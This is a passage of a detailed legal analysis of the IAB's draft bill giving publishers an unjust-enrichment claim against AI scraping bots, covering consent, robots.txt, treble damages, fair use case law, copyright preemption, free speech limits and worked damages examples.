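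Engineers haven't settled how to treat sites that express no preference either. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) is a draft standard for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. It would let sites allow or refuse AI training, other AI uses and search separately. If a site expresses no preference, the standard records it as "unknown" and lets each company choose a default. The IAB's draft bill, if read as requiring opt-in, would set that default for them.

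The draft bill is unclear about who must prove consent, which would matter in doubtful cases. Section 3(d) makes consent an affirmative defence, so the bot's owner must prove it, but section 3(a) makes the absence of consent part of the wrong. S. 2367 has the same overlap.

### Consent that doesn't count

Section 3(e) rejects consent obtained through coercion or deception. It also rejects consent that a company made a condition of using its product, if the AI use goes beyond what the product reasonably needs. This would matter most to search engines. Google could not easily argue that a publisher agreed to AI summaries by staying in its index, because a search engine can list links without summarizing the pages. Google might respond that summaries are now part of the product, and the draft doesn't explain how a court should decide what a product needs.

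Consent through "a general terms of service or terms of use" is also invalid. A site's terms can therefore make a bot's owner liable but can't protect the owner. This rule is hard to reconcile with the definition of consent, which seems to accept terms of service that clearly agree to a specific AI use. A careful publisher that wanted to license its content would put the permission outside its terms of service.

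The rule could complicate deals over user-written material. Google can argue that its agreement with Reddit means it follows the site's licensing terms. But Reddit got its rights to the posts when users accepted its general terms, a kind of consent that section 3(e) rejects. If a user sued, the court would have to decide whose consent Google needed.

### When damages triple

A plaintiff who wins can ordinarily recover money under the rules for restitution, lost profits and disgorgement, as well as legal fees and an order to stop. Damages triple if the person who deployed or commissioned the bot also did any of the following, "whether willfully or negligently":

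- failed to disclose accurately the bot's identity, nature, purpose and operational scope
- conflated the function of a search bot with that of a scraping bot, or the reverse
- failed to follow the directives or preference signals in robots.txt or a similar file.

Someone who controls a bot without having deployed or commissioned it can be liable under section 3(a), but isn't listed among those liable for treble damages. This may be an oversight.

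A stealth bot, which hides its identity or purpose from the site, fails the disclosure test. A bot that hides neither might also fail, because the test covers "operational scope", which the draft doesn't define. The term could mean how many pages the bot will take, or what its owner will do with them later. By convention, a crawler sends its name with each request, and Koster and colleagues recommend that it also describe its purpose, for example through a link to an explanatory page. There is no similar convention for disclosing operational scope.

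The clause on conflating bots is harder to apply because the draft defines neither a search bot nor a scraping bot, but it fairly clearly targets the use of one bot for both purposes. Digiday reported that Britain's competition regulator had complained a week earlier that Google gave publishers no useful way to allow search indexing while refusing AI training and summaries. If Google uses one bot for search and AI, a publisher has to accept both or disappear from search results.

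The RSL specification defines search as building an index and returning links and short excerpts, and excludes AI summaries. Keller and Thomson also exclude summaries, but their search category includes training an AI model if the company uses the model only for search. At an IETF meeting in April 2026, participants argued over whether a search engine needs to train models on pages to rank them, according to IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-aipref-01* (2026). Five months later, the working group still had no consensus on how to define search and AI training. Judges would have to decide what counts as search without an agreed definition, and companies they ruled against would face triple damages.

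The clause on robots.txt would change existing law the most. Goldman's *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* found only 17 American cases that mention the file or the protocol behind it, and concludes that nobody yet knows whether bots must obey. The paper was prompted by a December 2025 ruling in the publisher Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI. Ziff Davis claimed that by ignoring robots.txt, OpenAI had bypassed a technical barrier protecting its articles, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids. The judge dismissed the claim and compared the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". The ruling concerned only that statute, so robots.txt may still have force under other laws. Under the IAB draft, a company that ignored robots.txt would owe three times the damage it caused.

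The draft has no exception for pages that a person asks an AI system to open. If it became law as written, OpenAI and Perplexity could no longer exempt those visits from robots.txt without risking treble damages each time.

Because negligence is enough, small technical details could also be expensive. Koster and colleagues advise crawlers not to rely on a saved copy of robots.txt for more than 24 hours. Under RSL, a company may rely on a set of licensing terms for 30 days unless the site sets another period. Suppose that on Monday morning a publisher forbids training, and that afternoon a bot returns, still working from Sunday's copy. The company has followed the technical standard, which is good evidence of care, but under the draft that may not be enough to protect it.

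Publishers can also make mistakes when they state their preferences. Under the proposed IETF format, a label with a capital letter in the wrong place makes the site's preferences unreadable, so they count as unknown. The IAB draft doesn't address whether a company is negligent if it ignores a refusal that any person could understand but its software couldn't. Tripling what a company owes makes sense as a way to deter companies from disguising their bots or disregarding clear instructions, but the case for it is much weaker when the company made an honest mistake.

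### Who may sue

Section 3(b) allows "a person" to sue, and the definition of a person includes companies, associations and government bodies. The section doesn't require the plaintiff to own the content. Section 3(c), on treble damages, makes the bot's deployer liable to "the owner of the covered content". The plaintiff and the owner are the same party when a publisher that sues owns everything on its site, but they are often different.

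Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts. When it sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly taking them to train AI models, it brought no copyright claim and relied on breach of contract, unjust enrichment and other grounds, as Ropes & Gray note. Under the IAB draft, Reddit could argue that it may sue as a person whose site lost traffic, but any treble damages would seem to belong to the users. A newspaper would have the same problem with a freelance article if the writer kept the copyright.

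Other parts of the draft suggest that only owners are covered. Its language on disgorgement refers to the covered content "of the person", and its language on consent refers to "a person whose covered content" the defendant exploited. A court could conclude that only owners may sue at all, which would exclude Reddit. If both the site and the writer may sue, nothing in the draft stops each from claiming the value of the same article. S. 2367 avoids this problem by giving the claim to the individual whose data or work the defendant exploited.

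### Exemptions, arbitration and timing

Non-commercial academic research is exempt if the researchers anonymise the content and nobody makes money from it. Anonymising makes sense for medical records or browsing histories, but newspaper articles are usually about named people, and it is hard to see how anyone would anonymise them without spoiling them for research. Read strictly, this condition would make the exemption nearly useless for a university that wants to train a language model on news. S. 2367 has no such exemption, so the condition wasn't copied from that bill.

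The bill exempts individuals who use an AI product in line with its terms. They need this protection because someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a page arguably "causes a third party to deploy a bot". The exemption covers only individuals, so a business that builds an AI service into its own product, or has it summarise the news every morning, would need another defence.

The draft also makes arbitration clauses unenforceable if they would stop someone from suing under it. A publisher may have accepted such a clause when it opened an account with an AI company or an advertising platform. S. 2367 also invalidates advance agreements not to join a class action, but the IAB left that part out. Large publishers can afford their own lawsuits, but a travel blog with a small claim may need to share the cost with thousands of others, which a company's terms could still prohibit.

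The law would take effect 180 days after enactment, and until then AI companies could keep scraping pages under the existing rules. American courts presume that a new statute doesn't penalise what people did before it applied, and the draft has no clause to overcome that presumption. Companies would therefore probably not be liable for models trained on pages scraped before the law took effect, although a publisher might argue that continuing to operate such a model is a new violation.

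### How the IAB changed the Senate bill

The central phrase of both texts is the same: "appropriate, use, collect, process, sell, or otherwise exploit". So are the core of the consent definition, the rule that makes consent a defence, and the bans on coercion and on making unnecessary AI uses a condition of service. The IAB even made a copying slip. S. 2367 applies to conduct "in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce", and the draft has "in affecting". The main differences are these:

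| | S. 2367 | IAB draft |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | An individual | "A person", including a company |
| Protected material | Personal data and individuals' copyrighted works | Copyrighted content only |
| Conduct | Exploitation by any method | Using a bot for AI training or output |
| Consent | A clear, affirmative act | The same, or following the site's published terms |
| Sharing with third parties | Consent must name each one separately | No rule |
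| Tripling | Applies to the defendant's profits | Applies to damages, after one of the listed acts |
| Minimum award | $1,000 | None |
| Courts | Federal or state | Federal |
| State law | Stays in force and may go further | The draft overrides state laws on ownership of intellectual property |

The IAB also added the clause that supersedes fair use, a doctrine that S. 2367 doesn't mention.

Publishers most needed the IAB to change who can sue under the Senate bill. AdExchanger's *Sorry, LLMs* explains that the Senate bill protects material that belongs to individuals rather than to larger entities. A newspaper company that owns its reporters' articles couldn't sue under it. The IAB replaced "individual" with "person" almost throughout so that companies could sue.

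The IAB's other large change removed a legal risk to its own members. S. 2367 protects browsing history, IP addresses and advertising IDs, the codes that advertisers use to recognise a phone or other device. It also says that exploitation "includes" AI training and output, which suggests that other uses count too. Read literally, the bill would let people sue a company that collected their browsing history without their express consent to sell advertising, even if no AI was involved. A court might confine the bill to AI because of its title and examples, but an advertising company would not want to rely on that.

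The IAB deleted personal data from the list and changed "includes" to "means". The resulting bill covers copyrighted content and generative AI, but not the data that the advertising industry collects.

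## Why unjust enrichment instead of copyright, and would it work?

The IAB chose unjust enrichment because fair use is not a defence to it. Ziff Davis tried that claim against OpenAI under state law, and a federal judge dismissed it because the Copyright Act displaces most state claims about copying. The act doesn't stop Congress from creating a similar federal claim, so the IAB's theory could work. But one clause of the draft, read literally, would abolish fair use for everyone, and the Supreme Court regards fair use as part of what reconciles copyright with free speech.

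### The fair use test

Copyright owners have the exclusive right to copy their works, and both training and retrieval involve copying. An AI company without a licence therefore usually needs a defence. Section 107 of the Copyright Act tells judges to consider four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was
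- the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Purpose and market effect usually decide the case. To assess purpose, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning roughly that it does something the original doesn't. Google won the right to scan whole library books because it was building a search tool, which wouldn't substitute for reading them. In 2023, the Supreme Court made transformative use harder to show in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*. A magazine had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, and the Court held that this use served much the same purpose as the photograph Warhol had worked from, so his new style wasn't enough.

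Judges assess market effect by asking whether the use would replace the original or cost the owner licence fees. The nature of the work tends to help people who copy news, because factual writing gets weaker protection than fiction. The amount copied tends to help publishers, because AI companies copy whole articles, although judges tolerate that if the purpose requires it. The factors have no fixed weights, so publishers can seldom be confident of the result before they have paid for the lawsuit.

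### What judges have decided about training

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, Alsup considered each use of the authors' books separately. He called training "exceedingly transformative", MediaPost reported. He compared the authors' fear that Claude would produce competing books to complaining that schools teach children to write. But he found no excuse for downloading millions of pirated books to keep in a permanent library, and Anthropic settled that part of the case. The authors had not claimed that Claude's answers copied their books, so Alsup didn't decide whether such answers would be fair use. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review his reasoning.

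Two days later, Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He too found the use highly transformative, and said that the 13 authors therefore had to win decisively on market effect, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). They had offered no evidence of harm. Chhabria suggested they could have argued market dilution, meaning that a model trained on books can flood the market with competing ones, so that each author sells less even if the model copies nobody's sentences. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, sums up the ruling as "usually not fair use", with Meta winning because of "poor lawyering".

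The market dilution argument is stronger for romance novels than for breaking news. A model trained on old romances can write any number of new ones, but it can't report today's council meeting from last year's articles. To show market harm, a news publisher would probably have to rely on lost licence fees, or on the harm done when a chatbot fetches today's article.

The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in court decisions. A start-up called Ross wanted to train a rival search tool, and its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, using thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that this wasn't fair use. The court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters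 Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

Ross argued that its users never saw a headnote, only passages from court decisions, which nobody owns. The court replied that Ross and Westlaw both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so Ross's use was "minimally transformative, at best" (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). Ross could have written its questions from about ten million free court decisions, but using the headnotes was quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. Ross had taken less than a thousandth of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but this did not help its case. The court also counted market effect against Ross, which had hoped to replace Westlaw.

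The trial judge had also considered harm to a potential market for AI training data, according to Ohio State University Libraries' *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence 2026 Update* (2026). Counting this harm would help publishers a good deal, because several already sell licences to AI companies. Defendants object that the reasoning is circular, because a publisher loses a licence fee only if the law requires a licence.

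The ruling's reach is uncertain. Jahner (2026) explained in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's system wasn't generative, the headnotes weren't very creative, and the two products competed more directly than those in the cases against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The ruling also doesn't bind judges in New York or California, where publishers and authors have brought most of the large AI cases. Still, the court's reasoning should worry companies that make AI summaries, because a summary of a news story has the same purpose as the story, which is to tell readers the news. It is harder to argue that a model able to write software has the same purpose as the newspaper articles in its training data.

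A few months earlier, the same court had sided with the copier in a case that didn't involve AI. UpCodes republishes technical standards that governments have written into their building codes. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that the court thought this was probably fair use, even though UpCodes copied the text word for word. UpCodes was telling people what the law is, and the standards' owner hadn't proved that it was losing its market. Publishers suing AI companies would therefore be wise to bring good evidence of lost readers or lost licence fees.

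### The publishers' own cases

The lawsuit that matters most to news publishers has no fair use ruling yet. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, now handles the case alongside similar ones. The publishers claim infringement of 10.8 million works. OpenAI and Microsoft have asked Stein to rule before any trial that training is fair use. The parties were still waiting for his decision on 2 November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

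The federal government has sided with OpenAI, telling Stein that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, offered the court a brief supporting neither party. Wikimedia argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. It has an interest on both sides, since it favours free reuse of knowledge but loses readers to AI summaries.

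Music publishers are further along in their case against Anthropic. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that they asked the judge to rule that it was not fair use to train Claude on the lyrics of 499 songs or to produce those lyrics in its answers. Anthropic replied that training was fair use and that users, not Anthropic, cause any lyrics to appear. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported that the judge seemed open to the idea that training is fair use at a hearing in October. Later that month she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Neither remark is a reliable guide to how she will rule.

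Publishers have also lost one way of holding AI companies responsible for their users' infringement. After the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*, publishers withdrew their claim that the companies had materially contributed to it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Stein refused to let The New York Times and the Daily News add new theories of contributory infringement. Under the IAB draft, a bot's owner would be liable for what its system produces from the pages, no matter who typed the prompt.

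Another dispute is whether an AI summary infringes copyright. A summary that takes only facts doesn't, so the AI company doesn't need fair use. In 2025 Stein permanently dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting that ChatGPT's "abridgments" of its articles infringed, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein dismisses some but not all claims v. OpenAI and Microsoft* (2025). But two later rulings let other claims about summaries proceed, without deciding who should win. That October Stein allowed a claim by novelists about detailed summaries of their plots, and in November another New York judge, Colleen McMahon, allowed one by a group of publishers about the AI company Cohere's summaries of their news stories.

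The cases suggest that publishers have a stronger copyright claim over retrieval than over training, because a chatbot may reproduce much of a fetched article for someone who would otherwise have read it. The IAB's plan to remove fair use would therefore help publishers most with training, where they have the least evidence of harm. It would also help them with summaries that take only facts, which copyright doesn't protect.

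### What unjust enrichment requires

The IAB calls unjust enrichment "a straightforward concept" that goes back to the Romans. State courts developed the American version, and its details vary by state. In New York, a plaintiff must show that the defendant gained something, that the gain came at the plaintiff's expense, and that equity and good conscience don't permit the defendant to keep it.

An AI company clearly gains something from the articles it copies. Publishers would have more trouble showing that the gain came at their expense. They still have the articles after a bot copies them, so they would have to point to lost visits or licence fees. The hardest part would be showing that keeping the gain is unjust, because the law has no general rule that people must pay for benefits they get from others' work. A café next to a popular museum profits from the museum's visitors and owes the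 museum nothing. Search engines have copied publishers' pages for decades, mostly with publishers' approval. Cohen's main charge, "free riding", would therefore not be enough to prove unjust enrichment.

The IAB draft bypasses most of this. Anyone who uses a bot to exploit covered content without consent, and causes one of the listed results, "shall be unjustly enriched and be liable". Congress would already have decided that the enrichment was unjust, so the judge would not consider that question. The draft's "unjust enrichment" is closer to a new property right, with consent as its main defence.

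This weakens Hahn's reason for choosing unjust enrichment, as he gave it to Digiday. He is right that the claim has no fair use defence, but an AI company facing the traditional claim could still argue that its gain was fair. It could say that it took very little, that the publisher lost nothing, or that the public benefited, and judges consider much the same points under fair use. Under the draft, the company could not claim fair use or ask the judge to weigh the justice of the case.

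### The 1918 case about free riding on news

The Supreme Court once gave news agencies a remedy much like the one the IAB wants. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Associated Press (AP) accused a rival, the International News Service (INS), of taking its stories from early newspaper editions and public bulletin boards on the East Coast and telegraphing them to INS customers, sometimes after rewriting them. Because of the time difference, INS's customers on the West Coast could print the stories as early as AP's members there. INS belonged to William Randolph Hearst, whose company is now an IAB member and a possible plaintiff under the draft.

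The Court accepted that nobody owns the news itself. But it held that news was "quasi property" between competitors, and that INS was trying "to reap where it has not sown". INS had to wait before using AP's stories until they had lost their commercial value as news. Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that published facts and ideas become "free as the air to common use" and that Congress was better placed than judges to make exceptions. The IAB is now asking Congress for such an exception.

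Later courts took away most of the decision's force. In 1929 Learned Hand, an influential appeals judge, refused to apply it to copied silk patterns and confined it to cases much like the original. In 1938 the Supreme Court held in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* that federal judges can't create general common law, so the decision applied only where states adopted it. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory, the Court held that hard work alone doesn't earn copyright.

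What remains is the "hot news" claim that the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, described in *NBA v. Motorola* (1997). Motorola sold a pager that displayed basketball scores during games. The court said that a state may protect news only if:

- the plaintiff gathers information at a cost
- the information is time-sensitive
- the defendant free rides on the plaintiff's effort
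- the two compete directly
- such free riding would otherwise reduce the incentive to gather the information so much that it threatens the product's existence or quality.

The basketball league lost because Motorola paid its own people to watch the games and collect the scores. In 2011 the same court rejected a claim by investment banks against a website that reported their stock recommendations before the banks wanted them made public. The court thought the website was reporting news that the banks had made.

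Using an exclusive story to answer questions an hour after publication is fairly close to the conduct in the 1918 case, but training an AI system on a ten-year-old archive isn't, because the information is no longer time-sensitive. The last condition on the list is close to Cohen's prediction that few ad-supported publishers will survive. Publishers would have to prove that prediction to win a hot news claim, and the evidence so far falls well short. The IAB draft doesn't require fresh news, direct competition or a threat to a publisher's survival, so it goes much further than the Supreme Court did in 1918.

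### Why the same claim fails under state law

Since 1978, section 301 of the Copyright Act has preempted state rights that are equivalent to copyright. Stein's opinion in *In re OpenAI* (2025) sets out a two-part test. Federal law displaces a state claim if the claim concerns the kind of work that copyright covers, such as an article, and the right the plaintiff wants to enforce is equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to make copies. A claim survives if it requires something extra that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim, such as the time-sensitivity and direct competition in a hot news case.

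Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable and IGN, claimed that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training on its articles without paying. It argued that this claim went beyond copyright because using the articles to build new technology was distinct from reproducing them. Judge Stein rejected this argument on 15 December 2025. He wrote that the claim was still that OpenAI had used copyrighted works without permission, and that courts had uniformly held that the Copyright Act preempts such claims. He cited two California rulings that had dismissed similar claims over training by GitHub and Stability AI.

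Ziff Davis could still sue OpenAI for copyright infringement, but it lost its only claim about training to which fair use would not have been a defence. Hahn is right that unjust enrichment has no fair use defence, but in most disputes over copied articles, section 301 removes the claim before any defence is considered.

Other plaintiffs' claims have also failed. YouTube creators who sued OpenAI over scraped videos didn't oppose its request to dismiss their unjust enrichment claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Gets State Claims Cut From YouTubers' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). The New York Times and the Daily News brought claims of "unfair competition by misappropriation", which developed from the 1918 case, and Stein permanently dismissed those too.

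Publishers also can't avoid preemption by claiming only the facts in their articles. In *NBA v. Motorola*, the court held that section 301 can preempt a state claim about facts even though copyright doesn't protect them. Otherwise, states could give publishers control over material that Congress left free for everyone.

### Why Congress could create it

Section 301 removes rights that come from state law, but it also provides that the Copyright Act doesn't limit rights under any other federal statute. Trademark law and copyright, for example, can both apply to the same picture. If Congress passed the IAB draft, the new claim would come from a federal statute, so the ruling against Ziff Davis wouldn't apply to it.

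When the IAB released the draft, MediaPost raised the Ziff Davis problem, asking how the bill would fit with the Copyright Act given that a judge had already dismissed publishers' unjust enrichment claims. Hahn replied that the bill supersedes the act "to the extent there is any inconsistency between the two". He could have answered more narrowly that the act's preemption of state claims isn't inconsistent with a federal claim. His answer suggests that the bill would override any conflicting part of copyright law, although the bill's text mentions only section 107.

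This is why the IAB needs Congress. Digiday quotes Aaron Rubin, a lawyer at Gunderson Dettmer, who suggested that the group might go state by state if the federal effort failed, as privacy campaigners did. But section 301, which defeated Ziff Davis, would also apply to a state version of the IAB's claim. A state could perhaps regulate how bots identify themselves, because a disclosure rule isn't equivalent to copyright, but a state law that made AI companies pay for using articles would probably fail.

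### Would the draft abolish fair use?

Under section 4(a) of the IAB draft, the law "shall supersede Title 17, U.S. Code §107". MediaPost also asked why the draft needs this provision. Section 107 provides only that fair use "is not an infringement of copyright", so a company sued for unjust enrichment couldn't use it as a defence anyway.

The IAB probably included the clause to remove any doubt about whether fair use applies to the new claim. Without it, AI companies would argue that Congress can't have meant to penalise copying that the Copyright Act expressly permits. A court might accept that, because the new claim covers copyrighted works and closely resembles copyright. On this reading, section 4(a) only tells judges not to apply fair use in cases under the new law. OpenAI couldn't plead fair use against an unjust enrichment claim from The New York Times, but it still could against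 the newspaper's copyright claim.

But the clause doesn't contain that limit. It isn't confined to bots, AI or lawsuits under the draft, and a statute that supersedes another normally replaces it. Read literally, the clause would repeal fair use altogether. A critic who quotes a novel in a review, a comedian who parodies a song and a teacher who photocopies a page for a class could all lose the defence. So could newspapers, which quote other people's books, letters and broadcasts every day, and this would hurt many of the IAB's members.

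The point MediaPost noticed gives the literal reading some support. Judges try to give every clause some effect, and if section 107 never applied to unjust enrichment, superseding it only for unjust enrichment changes nothing. A publisher could therefore propose an intermediate reading, in which AI companies also lose fair use in copyright cases, but only for conduct the draft covers. It could then sue for both copyright infringement and unjust enrichment without facing a fair use defence.

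Nothing suggests that the IAB wants to end fair use generally, and a court would probably adopt the narrow reading. The Supreme Court has said that Congress doesn't "hide elephants in mouseholes", meaning make enormous changes through vague or minor provisions. Judges also prefer readings that avoid constitutional trouble. Hahn's phrase "to the extent there is any inconsistency" supports the narrow reading too, although courts give almost no weight to a lobbyist's remark to a reporter. Congress could remove the problem by saying instead that section 107 is no defence to a claim under this law.

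### State laws on "intellectual property ownership"

The rest of section 4(a) would preempt "any state laws regarding intellectual property ownership". The IAB's reason for including this is unclear. States don't issue copyrights or patents, but their laws often determine who owns them. California limits an employer's right to inventions that employees make in their own time. State courts decide whether a divorced spouse owns part of a novel's copyright, and who inherits it when the novelist dies. Arkansas passed a law in 2025 on who owns content made with generative AI.

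States also create some intellectual property rights themselves. They protect trade secrets, and many let people control the commercial use of their own name or face. Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act added protection for voices in response to AI imitations. If "ownership" covers whether such rights exist at all, the clause could remove protections that musicians and actors fought for. None of this has much to do with scraping, and the draft doesn't replace the rules it would displace. Courts might even need those rules to apply the draft, since they have to know who owns an article before awarding its owner treble damages.

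The clause could also hurt publishers. Reddit's claim that Anthropic broke its terms of service depends on state contract law, as do many other complaints about scraping. Contract law doesn't normally govern who owns intellectual property, so these claims should survive the clause. But "regarding" is a loose word, and an AI company would argue that a contract restricting the use of articles regards ownership of them. Publishers would then have to defend a right they already have.

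### Free speech and the limits of Congress's power

The Constitution allows Congress to give authors exclusive rights in their writings for "limited Times". *Feist* holds that this power doesn't extend to facts. The IAB draft relies instead on Congress's much wider power over interstate commerce. Appeals courts have used that power to uphold a federal ban on bootleg recordings of concerts, although live performances aren't writings. The Supreme Court hasn't decided how far Congress can use its commerce power to avoid the limits on copyright.

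The draft covers only copyrighted works, which helps the IAB here. The new right would end when an article's copyright ended, and it wouldn't cover material that was never copyrighted. Congress considered broader bills to protect databases in the late 1990s and enacted none, partly because critics thought they would restrict the use of facts.

Free speech is a bigger problem. Copyright limits speech by stopping people from repeating other people's words, and the First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), publishers and others challenged a law that added 20 years to copyright terms. The Supreme Court upheld the law and explained that copyright has built-in safeguards for speech because it leaves ideas and facts free and permits fair use. The Court said judges needn't examine a copyright law further under the First Amendment if Congress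 hasn't "altered the traditional contours of copyright protection".

In *Golan v. Holder* (2012), the Court also upheld a law that restored copyright in foreign works that Americans had been free to use, and again pointed out that Congress had left both safeguards in place. The IAB draft removes fair use from its new claim. If "using any covered content" includes taking only the facts from an article, the draft weakens the other safeguard too. AI companies would then have a good argument that the shortcut in *Eldred* doesn't apply.

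That wouldn't make the law unconstitutional. A court would have to examine it in the ordinary way, and the IAB has several good replies. The first is that Congress has already restricted access to copyrighted works without a fair use defence. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks on films and other works, and many courts don't accept fair use as a defence. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld that ban. It noted that the Supreme Court had never held that the Constitution requires fair use, and that people could still quote or discuss a film by other means. In 2024 another appeals court rejected a First Amendment challenge to the whole ban.

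The IAB could similarly argue that restricting bots would still leave people free to read an article, quote it, criticise it and repeat its facts. The draft restricts only automated copying for generative AI and exempts individual users. But *Corley* came before *Eldred*, and the ban on breaking locks doesn't apply to pages that anyone can open in a browser. The government also grants exemptions from that ban every three years, and the IAB draft has no comparable procedure.

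The Supreme Court has also accepted laws against free riding. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), a television station showed a human cannonball's entire 15-second act on the news without his consent. The Court held that the First Amendment didn't prevent him from suing, and said the purpose of such claims was to prevent unjust enrichment. In 1987 it upheld a federal statute that gave the US Olympic Committee control over the word "Olympic" without the usual trademark defences, and cited the 1918 news case in support. These precedents are useful to the IAB, but Zacchini could sue because the station had shown his entire act, whereas the draft would let a publisher sue over an answer that used one sentence of an article.

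If a court saw the draft as regulating business conduct without favouring any viewpoint, it would probably ask whether the law serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The closest favourable precedent is *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that made cable companies carry local television stations. Congress had feared that free broadcast television would decline without the law, and the Court deferred to that prediction because Congress had collected a large body of evidence for it. Cohen makes a similar argument for protecting free, ad-supported websites.

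Congress would need better evidence than the IAB has offered. To justify a rule on AI summaries, it could cite Agarwal and Sen's experiment, in which the summaries reduced clicks to other sites by more than a third. It has no evidence nearly as strong on training. Congress could therefore more easily defend a law confined to summaries that take a publisher's wording and replace a visit to its site. The present draft also covers training, short quotations and perhaps bare facts, so a court could reasonably find that it restricts far more speech than the evidence justifies.

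## How much would an AI company have to pay?

A publisher that won a lawsuit under the IAB draft could recover its own loss plus whatever the AI company earned from the publisher's pages. The draft sets no amount for either, and market prices range from a tenth of a cent for one page to $50 million a year for a large publisher's output. Many awards would probably be small unless damages were tripled, because a publisher would struggle to prove how much the AI company earned from its pages or how many readers it lost to the AI system.

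### What a court could award

Under section 3(b) of the IAB draft, the AI company must pay the publisher either the reasonable value of the content (roughly what a licence would have cost) or the profit the publisher lost, including from visits that went elsewhere, whichever is greater. The company must also hand over its own profits from using the content and pay the publisher's reasonable legal costs. The judge can also order it to stop.

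Suppose a chatbot company fetches a travel site's articles without consent and uses them to answer questions. A licence would have cost $60,000. The site loses 4 million visits and, at $20 of profit per thousand visits, $80,000 in profit. The company makes $30,000 in profit from the articles. The site would recover the larger of the licence fee and its lost profit, which is $80,000, plus the company's $30,000 profit, for a total of $110,000 before legal costs.

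Section 3(c) provides for "treble damages" if the company also hid its bot's identity or ignored robots.txt, but it doesn't specify what to triple, and the list of remedies in section 3(b) never uses the word "damages". The table gives the possible results, along with the result under S. 2367 if an individual owned the site.

| Rule | Calculation | Award |
|---|---|---|
| IAB draft, no tripling | $80,000 + $30,000 | $110,000 |
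| IAB draft, only the loss tripled | 3 × $80,000 + $30,000 | $270,000 |
| IAB draft, everything tripled | 3 × ($80,000 + $30,000) | $330,000 |
| S. 2367 | the greater of $80,000 and 3 × $30,000 | $90,000, plus any punitive damages |

The $270,000 reading seems better. Lawyers normally use "damages" for compensation and treat the surrender of profits as a separate remedy. The IAB had the Senate bill's wording, which expressly triples the defendant's profits, and dropped it. Digiday also understood the clause to mean three times the losses. Still, a court might prefer the larger figure, because tripling a small proven loss would hardly affect a company with large profits. A company could also argue that restitution isn't "damages" either, in which case a publisher that recovered the value of its content would not have that amount tripled.

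The draft doesn't rule out double counting. Some of the chatbot company's $30,000 might come from advertisements shown to people who would otherwise have visited the travel site, and the site's $80,000 already covers those visits. The Copyright Act prevents this by excluding any of the infringer's profits already counted in the copyright owner's losses. A judge would probably apply the same rule here.

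The draft also has no minimum award. Under copyright law, an owner can choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 504* (2025) sets them at $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If the travel site had 500 separately registered articles, winning a copyright case would normally bring it at least $375,000, more than the IAB draft would give it even with everything tripled. At $750 per work, damages for the 10.8 million works in the publishers' case against OpenAI and Microsoft would total $8.1 billion.

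A publisher can recover those sums only if it wins the argument over fair use and registered its works in time. The parts of a compilation also count as one work, so a newspaper that registers whole issues might recover for each issue rather than each article. Even so, a large publisher with good records could win less under the IAB draft than under current law, though it would have a better chance of winning.

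The U.S. Senate bill guarantees a successful plaintiff at least $1,000 and allows punitive damages with no stated limit. The IAB draft has no minimum award, which would hurt small publishers more than large ones. A blogger whose articles were worth $200 would have little reason to sue under the draft, and few lawyers would take the case in the hope of collecting their fees at the end.

Obeying a court order could cost an AI company more than paying damages. A company that retrieves pages can stop fetching a site and delete its stored copies. Removing one site's articles from a finished model is much harder, so a strict order might force the company to retrain the model. But in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that winning doesn't automatically entitle a plaintiff to an injunction, and that judges must compare the hardship to each side.

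### What a publisher would have to prove

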